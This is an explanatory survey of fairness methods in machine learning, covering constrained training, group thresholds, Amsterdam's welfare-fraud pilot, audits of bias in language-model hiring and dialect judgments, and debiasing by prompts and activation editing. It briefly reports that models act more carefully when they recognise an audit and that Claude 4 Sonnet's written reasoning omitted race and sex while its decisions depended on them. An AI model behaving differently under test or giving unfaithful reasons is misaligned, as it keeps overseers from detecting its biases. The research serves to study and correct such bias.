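Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, put the condition on the predictions instead. For demographic parity, training has to solve this problem:

minimise the error rate, subject to |selection rate in group g − overall selection rate| ≤ ε for every group g

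The developer chooses ε, the largest deviation to allow. For equalized odds, the same kind of condition applies separately to people who have the outcome and people who lack it. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model and measure how often it selects people from each group.
2. If it selects group A too often, add a charge for selecting anyone in A and a discount for selecting anyone in B.
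3. Combine these charges with the usual cost of a mistake, and train a new model that minimises the total cost over the training files.
4. Measure the selection rates again, adjust the charges, and repeat until neither a new model nor new charges would make much difference.
5. Keep the models from all the rounds, and pick one of them at random for each new decision.

The approach is called a "reduction" because it turns a constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples, so it works with any type of model that can be trained on weighted examples. It cannot enforce calibration or predictive parity, because those measures group people by the model's predictions, which change with each round of training.

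When the model has each person's group as an input, the penalties that enforce the constraint give each group a different selection threshold. Suppose a mistake adds 1 to the total penalty, selecting someone from group A adds 0.2, and selecting someone from group B subtracts 0.2. For an applicant in group A whose chance of being suitable is p, the average penalty is (1 − p) + 0.2 for selection and p for rejection. Selection therefore has the lower penalty only if p is above 0.6. In group B, it has the lower penalty if p is above 0.4.

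If the model does not take group membership as an input, it can apply the adjustments only through proxies. An applicant whose file suggests a 75% chance of belonging to group B gets an average adjustment of 0.1 in their favor, so their threshold is 0.45. The lower threshold also helps members of group A whose files resemble those of group B. Members of B whose files look typical of A face a higher threshold than other members of B.

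Choosing a model at random for each applicant can give identical applicants different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that avoids this by trying a range of penalties for disparity and keeping the single model that best balances accuracy and fairness. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, notes that the gap between two groups can be twice the limit the developer set (ε). If ε is five percentage points, one group's selection rate can be five points above the overall rate and the other's five points below.

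The constraint also holds more reliably for the training files than for new applicants. The margin of error that Agarwal and colleagues derive typically shrinks with the square root of the number of files, so it is about ten times as large for a group with 100 files as for one with 10,000. *FIFA* (2022) presents a method that can be added to theirs and reports that it made both accuracy and fairness carry over better to new data. The guarantee is still weakest for small groups, which are often the ones a developer most wants to protect.

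### Setting a threshold for each group

The simplest method keeps the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose the thresholds. A bank that wants to equalise only the false negative rates adjusts each group's threshold until the same share of people who would repay gets a loan in every group.

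Equalized odds is harder because two error rates have to match. Suppose a threshold of 620 in group B approves 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The score predicts better in group A, where a threshold of 650 approves 60% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, and a threshold of 600 approves 80% and 30%. The bank can match group B's rates by approving everyone in group A above 650 and a random half of those between 600 and 650. But a single threshold in group A might have approved 74% of repayers for the same 20% of defaulters, so the random selection makes decisions in group A worse without improving any in group B.

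Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of several rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from any borrower with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of what it could earn by setting a separate threshold for each racial group to maximize profit.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
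| Equal false negative rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one threshold for everyone, Black people who would have repaid their loans were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid theirs. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Equalized odds was expensive for the lender because it had to be as inaccurate for every group as it was for the group whose defaults its score predicted worst. It also made getting a loan slightly harder for reliable borrowers in every group.

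Hardt and colleagues defend requiring equal false negative rates partly because of the incentive this creates. If a lender knows little about a small group, a single threshold lets it turn away many of the group's reliable borrowers while losing little money. Requiring equal rates makes the lender bear the cost of its poor predictions, and the lender, unlike the borrowers, can buy better data. This is a good argument where better data exist, though borrowers who get loans they cannot repay also bear some of the cost.

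The deployer has to know each applicant's group to apply these thresholds. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, a 2024 paper, also covers the case where the deployer does not. In that case, the method trains a second model to estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, and uses those probabilities to adjust the decision. Like constrained training without the protected attribute, it relies on proxies.

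### Whether elaborate methods beat simple thresholds

Agarwal and colleagues compared their constrained training method with reweighing, relabelling and group thresholds on four datasets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. Their method generally matched or beat the others. Reweighing was efficient but often left a substantial disparity. Group thresholds removed the disparity but sometimes caused more errors than constrained training did at a similar level of disparity.

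*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that two mistakes have distorted comparisons between adjusting thresholds and other methods of reducing disparities. Researchers usually required exact equality between groups when they adjusted thresholds but allowed other methods a small gap, and allowing a small gap can preserve much more accuracy. They also started from different underlying models, so a method could look better only because its model's scores were more accurate.

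Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing" to correct the second mistake. They take a model trained to be fair and choose new thresholds for each group that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They then pick the model with the most accurate scores and adjust its thresholds again, this time allowing a gap of zero, one percentage point, two points and so on.

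"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" evaluates about 11,000 models trained on six datasets, mostly from a US census survey. On each census task, it compares 20 combinations of model type and fairness method, with 50 versions of each. At every level of disparity between groups, the most accurate model with adjusted thresholds was at least as accurate as every other model, within the margin of error. Adjusting the thresholds also took little computation, while the main method of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

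A theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain this. If a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting the thresholds gives close to the best possible decisions under equalized odds. Modern methods probably get close to the best possible scores on tables of census data. The more elaborate fairness methods still had some use, since the most accurate scores on three of the five census tasks came from a model trained with one of them.

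The study is strong evidence for a fairly narrow claim. It tested equalized odds on tabular data and did not cover text, images, or reweighing. Its main practical limit is that group thresholds require the deployer to know each applicant's race or sex and be allowed to use it. An employer that can't do this has to choose among methods that use race or sex only during training. Kamiran and Calders treat group thresholds as the standard that such methods can approach but not beat, since a model without the attribute has less information.

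### What fairness costs in accuracy

Suppose the employer in the earlier example had a perfect model, which selected exactly the 30 people in group A and the 10 in group B whom managers had rated suitable. To select 20 from each group, it would have to reject ten suitable people in A and accept ten unsuitable people in B. That is 20 mistakes in 100 decisions. Kamiran and Calders give the general formula for a perfect model that keeps the total number of selections fixed:

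loss of accuracy = 2 × (share of people in A) × (share in B) × (reduction in the gap)

Here it gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40, or 20 points. If group B made up only a tenth of applicants, closing the same gap would lower accuracy by about seven points. The size of the trade-off also depends on the fairness measure. Requiring equalized odds would not reduce accuracy in either case, because a perfect model already satisfies it.

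When a model is imperfect, the first reductions in a disparity add relatively few mistakes. Suppose the employer rejects an applicant in group A with a 52% chance of being suitable and accepts one in group B with a 48% chance. A hundred swaps like this would add about eight mistakes, while a hundred swaps with chances of 90% and 10% would add 160. A developer who starts with the borderline cases can therefore remove part of a disparity with few added mistakes, but each further reduction adds more than the last. Consistent with this, Agarwal and colleagues found that most methods could greatly reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census dataset, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious job.

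Insisting on exact equality can be wasteful for the same reason. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing the error rates to differ by five points removed the need to decide any cases at random.

A small drop in accuracy can cost a lot of money. For the lender in the credit score study, approving a defaulter cost about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Accuracy weights those two mistakes equally, so a lender cannot work out how much money it will lose from a report that fairness lowered accuracy by one point.

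All of these figures depend on the label being right. Suppose that 20 people in each group were really suitable, but prejudiced managers gave good ratings to ten unsuitable people in group A and bad ratings to ten suitable people in group B. A model that selected the 40 suitable people would make no mistakes, but measured against the managers' ratings, it would get 20 of the 100 people wrong. Fairness would then appear to reduce accuracy only because the label was biased.

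As in the earlier arrest example, the files look the same whether the ratings are correct or biased. If the ratings are correct, enforcing parity means hiring ten people who cannot do the job and turning away ten who can. If they are biased, maximising accuracy repeats the prejudice. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they do so anyway because any alternative requires assumptions about whose labels are wrong. That is reasonable for comparing methods in a paper, but an employer deciding whom to hire has to make those assumptions.

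### Equally accurate models with different disparities

The trade-off also assumes that the developer has already found the best model available at a given level of accuracy. Usually, many models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose a bank tests two models on 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group would repay.

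| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused in A and B | 5 and 15 | 10 and 10 |
| Defaulters approved in A and B | 15 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| Correct decisions overall | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate in A and B | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% |

A bank that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model, and might use the first because it trained that one first. Such differences can arise from the choice of inputs, the random starting weights or the training settings. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each method partly because earlier research had shown that changing the settings alone produces a wide range of disparities.

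A developer can train many models, discard those that fall below a required level of accuracy, and choose the one with the smallest disparity from the rest. In American law, the chosen model may count as a less discriminatory alternative. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that such alternatives nearly always exist, so companies in areas such as lending, housing and employment should have a duty to look for them before using a model. The argument is persuasive because the search takes few resources. But models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about many individuals, so an applicant whom the chosen model refuses may learn that another would have approved her.

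A developer's failure to find a less discriminatory model is weak evidence that none exists, since the developer may not have searched thoroughly. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun present a method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. It either finds a less discriminatory model that performs well enough or proves that there isn't one. The proof covers only linear models and the available data, so a different type of model or a new input could still do better.

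A search that succeeds may also mislead, because the model with the smallest measured gap is partly the luckiest one. Suppose a bank trains 20 models that would all, in the long run, approve 50% of group A and 40% of group B. It tests them on 200 people from each group. Chance typically moves the measured gap by about five points in either direction. If each model's luck were independent, the smallest of the 20 gaps would on average be less than one point. The bank would think it had almost eliminated the disparity, and the next applicants would bring back the full ten points. With 20,000 people from each group, the smallest gap would be about nine points. (Models that a bank tests on the same people share some of their luck, so the effect is usually weaker than this.)

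*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) shows that once everyone's outcomes are known, it is almost always possible to construct a rule that would have been fairer and just as accurate. For example, someone could add an exception to the bank's model approving three particular people in group B who were refused but are now known to be reliable. The new rule would look fairer and more accurate, but the exception would not improve decisions about future applicants. The comparison therefore has to use data that played no part in choosing the model, and a claimant should not win with a model that works only in hindsight. The paper also shows that finding the best alternative can be computationally very hard, though simple searches often find a better one, so a company should not escape liability by saying that a complete search is impossible.

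### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried reweighing on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

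The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it considered an unnecessary investigation a burden that groups should bear equally.

The first model failed this test. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. By another measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. Of the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch.

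The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which developers seldom do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency to the model, wrongly flagging Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people and women more often than men.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among those judged not worth investigating, it did the reverse. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew.

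In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, staff checked each flagged case before a full investigation. The bias was now the reverse of the original model's. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than those chosen by caseworkers.

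A low threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries. A model trained on the first group would greatly overestimate the number of problems in the second. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this, but that the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

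Nobody has established the cause of the reversal. The training cases came from people who had already aroused suspicion, so weights that balanced the groups in that data may not have balanced them among ordinary applicants. The labels also depended on staff judgement, which the city admitted was subjective. Chance may have played a part too, since a short pilot produces only a limited number of wrongful flags in each group. The published analysis has limits because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests themselves. They could not fully reproduce some of their earlier results.

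The city dropped the project because the model was biased and no better than the caseworkers, and because political pressure was growing. The accounts differ on when this happened. Lighthouse Reports' analysis gives late November 2023, their article *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives autumn 2024, and the register lists the system as out of use since September 2023.

Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that developers should address the causes of discrimination instead of applying "some optimization on top". She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had objected on similar grounds before the pilot began. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent,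 so screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate. That objection would have applied even if the reweighting had worked, because spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups does not reduce their number.

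## What tests of language models find

Language models usually have no fixed list of inputs and no label to check their answers against, so researchers mostly use paired tests. Each test covers only the models, task and wording the researchers chose. But the same general model may rank nurses for one employer, suggest salaries for another and advise a hospital on pain relief. Rewording a request can also change the model's answer.

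Language models can also give different answers to the same request. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of exact repeats. If an auditor changed a patient's race and 8% of the agent's decisions changed, that alone would not be evidence of racial bias.

### Stated race, sex and disability

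In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 American occupations. For each occupation, they generated 100 fictitious candidates from official labour statistics. They wrote eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A model then read two résumés and had to choose one by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

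The two candidates always had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of each trait:

ln(P₁/P₂) = β₁ × female + β₂ × Black + β₃ × disabled + effects of qualifications and order

P₁ and P₂ are the chances that the model picks each candidate. "Female" is 1 if only the first candidate is a woman, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise, and the other traits are coded the same way. For the 20 instruction-tuned models, meaning those that had gone through post-training, β₁ was 0.119. Since e^0.119 = 1.13, these models picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. In 100 direct choices between the two, they would pick the woman about 53 times.

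| | Instruction-tuned models | Wins in 100 direct choices | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more often | 53 | 4% more positive responses |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 8% more often | 52 | 32% fewer |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 6% less often | 48 | 41% fewer |

The human figures come from a review of 169 experiments with fictitious applications. The comparison is loose, because an employer could call back both applicants, while the model had to reject one. The human figure for race also varies between studies, and was only about 9% in Kline and colleagues' experiment with large US employers. Whichever figure is used, the models' preference ran in the opposite direction.

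Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied more. On average the models penalised disabled candidates, but some favoured them. The penalty was about 11% for candidates with no work experience, whose skills did not appear on the résumé, and 7% for the rest. Wang and colleagues compare this to human employers who rely on assumptions about a group when they know little about an applicant.

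Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. An employer that checked only the four-fifths rule would miss this effect, because men's selection rate would be about 89% of women's. A popular model could apply the same preference at thousands of companies, whereas human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers.

The résumés stated each candidate's sex, race and disability in a separate block of text. Few real applicants state their race on a résumé, so the experiment measures how models respond to stated traits, which may differ from how they respond to hints.

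### What post-training changed

The other nine models had only been pre-trained, so Wang and colleagues could form ten matched pairs, each consisting of an instruction-tuned model and a pre-trained version of it.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.6% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates | 1.9% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled candidates | 3.4% less often | 8% less often |

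In the regression's units, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the pre-trained models had barely used the résumés. Post-training also increased the weight on education, experience, grades and skills by 235% to 352%, so much of the change came from models making more definite choices overall.

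The disability penalty grew more slowly than any of the weights on qualifications. Before post-training, a disability counted against a candidate as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education, and afterwards it counted as much as having about 0.9 fewer years. Post-training still left disabled candidates with fewer job offers, but these figures aren't evidence that it made disability more important relative to qualifications. The advantage for women and Black candidates grew slightly faster than the weights on qualifications.

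To explain why disability fared worst, the researchers examined the post-training examples for the Olmo 3 family, the only models they tested whose training data is fully public. Of the about 110,000 examples that concern safety, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The imbalance is larger among examples that argue for a group's equality, where disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

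A model with fewer such examples plausibly learns less about treating disabled people equally. But the evidence is a correlation in one family of models, and the researchers did not retrain a model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty disappeared. The correlation is also imperfect, since race had more examples about equality than gender did, but women gained the larger advantage across the models as a whole. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a norm of ignoring traits is a poor fit for disability, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers.

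### Tests that signal identity by name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the classic résumé experiments more closely. Using about 6,000 real job postings, they asked 14 models to answer yes or no on whether to invite an applicant to a phone screening. To test the effect of race, they had each model judge 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

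GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. The answer was yes only for the white name in 953 of them and only for the Black name in 443. Across all pairs tested, that difference of 510 gave white names an advantage of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by up to three points, and four showed no clear gap.

The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for either race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality.

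That history is based on a single model from 2023. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports that models from around the same time, including GPT-3.5, were on average about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. A preference for men was therefore not typical of every early model or way of asking.

Two other audits that used names found little or no racial gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When the models rated applications one at a time, they slightly favored minority names, by about half as much as in an earlier study of charitable aid. In Young and Matthews's audit, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The method was probably sensitive enough, since it detected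 artificial disparities that the researchers had planted.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain treatment, indicating the patient's race and sex by name or by direct statement. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel was significant after correction. Differences in pain ratings were negligible. The evidence on opioids was less precise, and their first experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

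### Why the results differ

Two of the hiring studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and got different results. The model favoured women when Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's sex and made it choose between two people. It showed no gap when Gao and colleagues changed the applicant's name and asked for a yes or no on each applicant separately.

The form of the question probably explains part of this. In a yes-or-no test, a slight preference changes the answer only for borderline applicants, because a strong applicant gets a yes under either name. When a model has to choose between two similar people, a slight preference can decide the outcome. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested called a tie whenever two applications had identical content, but Wang and colleagues did not allow ties. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first helped an applicant as much as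 any demographic difference they measured.

A model may also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. Most of the models in Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment were more likely to hire women but offered them lower pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap when five models, most of them several years old, suggested salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model suggested higher salaries for the male versions, by an average of 1% to 2.8%.

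Results also depend on how a test signals identity. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller experiment that separated the two, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three fifths of the pay gap wherever they had a detectable effect, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, cautions that names that suggest race also suggest social class, so a gap between two names may partly reflect class.

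The wording of a job advertisement can make a model's recommendations differ by sex or race. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) told six small models a candidate's sex or race and asked how strongly they would recommend a job to that candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. Stating a trait therefore does not always help the disadvantaged group, although Wang and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. Including realistic details about an employer can also reveal a bias that a simpler test misses.

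Finally, a model may behave more carefully when it recognises a test, so a good result may not carry over to a recruiter's ordinary request. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an audit when its purpose was obvious.

### Bias against dialects

A model can produce favorable descriptions of a group and still produce harsh ones of its members when their identity is only implied. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in models up to GPT-4 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave the models tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and others in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like without mentioning race.

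The models linked the dialect to adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". On average, these associations were more negative than any recorded in surveys of Americans' views of African Americans since 1933. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable, including "brilliant".

The bias affected decisions too. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are evidence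 of a bias but don't predict its effect in a real trial.

Post-training improved only what the models said directly about African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, and scored the adjectives each model associated with a group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for African Americans rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The average for speakers of African American English went from −1.1 to −1.0, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that developers knew about open racism and trained against it, but common feedback datasets had no examples that taught models to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

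The problem persists in later models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 era on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. All three generally gave the standard English versions better ratings for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and generally grew when they compared two, by an average of about 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

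The problem also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on passages in standard German and seven regional dialects. In one task, a model had to send the dialect writer and the standard German writer to different recruitment stalls, one for psychiatrists and one for farmworkers. Across tasks of this kind, GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the option that required less education about 95% of the time. Because a forced choice can turn even a slight preference into a consistent result, this does not mean that the model thought dialect speakers much less capable. In a separate word-association test, most models judged dialect more harshly than standard German with random errors added, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the bias.

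In both of these studies, naming the dialect often made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues found favourable answers when they named the group, but they named a race, and developers have probably trained models much more thoroughly on how to talk about race than about dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues found more dialect prejudice in larger models, and Bui and colleagues found the same when they compared sizes within a model family. An employer therefore cannot assume that switching to a more capable model will remove this bias.

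### Traits that few tests cover

A good result on tests for race or sex bias is weak evidence about bias on other traits. GPT-5 Mini favoured women in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and in Bui and colleagues' experiment it steered speakers of German dialects towards jobs that need less education. An employer that tested the model only for bias against women would have found none, and would have missed its bias against men and dialect speakers.

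Age has received little attention in these audits. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave both applicants in each pair the same age. Yet Keita and colleagues report that the review of experiments with human employers found discrimination against older and disabled applicants at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. Evidence from medicine also suggests that age deserves separate tests, since a hospital that tests only for racial bias could approve a harmful model. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which models changed priorities in harmful ways because of a patient's age, homelessness or history of drug use, but not because of race.

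There is even less evidence on religion and class. Keita and colleagues included Arab applicants, whom most audits leave out, but an Arab name is only an indirect sign of religion. These experiments usually vary class only by accident, by using names that suggest both race and income. To measure its effect, researchers would have to vary signs of class while keeping race and qualifications the same.

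## Training and editing language models to decide fairly

An employer that finds a bias in a language model can change its instructions to the model. Anyone with the model's weights can alter the numbers the model computes while processing a résumé. The developer can also change the post-training that shaped the model's behavior.

### Asking the model to ignore race and sex

Instructions looked very effective at first. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 yes-or-no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or issue a visa. "Yes" was always the answer the person concerned would want. The researchers varied that person's details to cover every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions, and recorded how likely the model was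 to answer yes.

Their measure of bias uses the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. A group's score is its average log odds minus the average for the baseline group, white men aged 60. If the baseline group has a 50% chance of a yes, a group with a score of 1 has a 73% chance. Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

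The researchers added a paragraph to the end of each question. In one of the best versions, they explained that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the full profile but that the law forbade using protected characteristics, and they told the model to decide "as though no protected characteristics had been revealed". The average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. A model could also score zero by approving everyone, so the researchers compared the new decisions with the old ones. The correlation was about 0.92, so the model still distinguished between applicants much as before.

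In the same experiment, the style of the question affected the score about as much as the choice of instruction did. Emotional phrasing, such as telling the model how important the choice was, increased the bias, and a formal bulleted list reduced it.

Gerszberg and colleagues had less success with instructions to models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. They told the models to uphold the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by judging candidates fairly, or asked for a reason with each answer. Neither approach reliably reduced the differences in how the models treated men and women, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The mention of diversity may have been part of the problem, since a model could take it as a request to favour women. Their measure of bias was based on p-values, so it reflected the strength of the statistical evidence for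 a gap more than the size of the gap.

### Company details bring the bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the hiring task is more realistic. They used hypothetical scenarios like those of Tamkin and colleagues and 111 real résumés from IT workers. They changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every request included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In this simple setup, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

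Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include. These were the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings stayed in place, but gaps in interview rates now reached 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, went from a racial gap of 2 points to one of 11. The commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Claude Sonnet) followed a less predictable pattern:

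| What the request contained | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Résumé and warning only | Close to zero |
| Details about Meta, answer yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Details about Meta, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Details about Meta, reasoning first, top 10% only | The gap returned |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's careers page mentions people "from all backgrounds", so the researchers suspected the models were responding to this language. They deleted every such phrase and repeated the test, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

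A stricter standard may explain part of the effect, since it can put more candidates near the borderline, where a slight preference matters most. Describing a company as demanding might also raise the standard, though this is a guess. An employer that tests its warning on one request can't be very confident that it will work on the next, because a new paragraph about the company can undo the warning's effect.

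### What the written reasons leave out

An employer may not be able to catch the bias by reading the model's reasoning. In the tests where the commercial models had a clear gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or sex as a reason.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length before answering, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor in those cases. Random variation may explain some of these changes, but it would not by itself produce a 10-point gap in one direction.

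Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem, as in hard mathematics. Almost any résumé contains reasons to accept and to reject the candidate, so a model can plausibly justify either decision, as human selection panels could.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers added one line to anonymous résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network for people in technology. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white and in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and subject strengths, and Morehouse admits only men, so this result alone does not prove that the models were inferring race. The researchers got better evidence by editing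 the models.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

A warning has to work on every request that an employer might write. Karvonen and Marks tried instead to stop the model from using race and sex at all. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, which the later layers use. A trait such as sex often corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that men's résumés tend to lie further one way along it and women's further the other way. The method finds this direction and puts every résumé at the same point on it:

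1. Give the model many short texts about people of two groups, such as Black and white applicants. At each layer, average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, and rescale the whole list to a length of 1. The result is the direction u.
3. Find where each average lies along u by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, written r·u. Take the midpoint, b = (r₁·u + r₂·u)/2.
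4. When the model reads a new résumé, move each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The researchers did this for race and for sex, at every word and in every layer.

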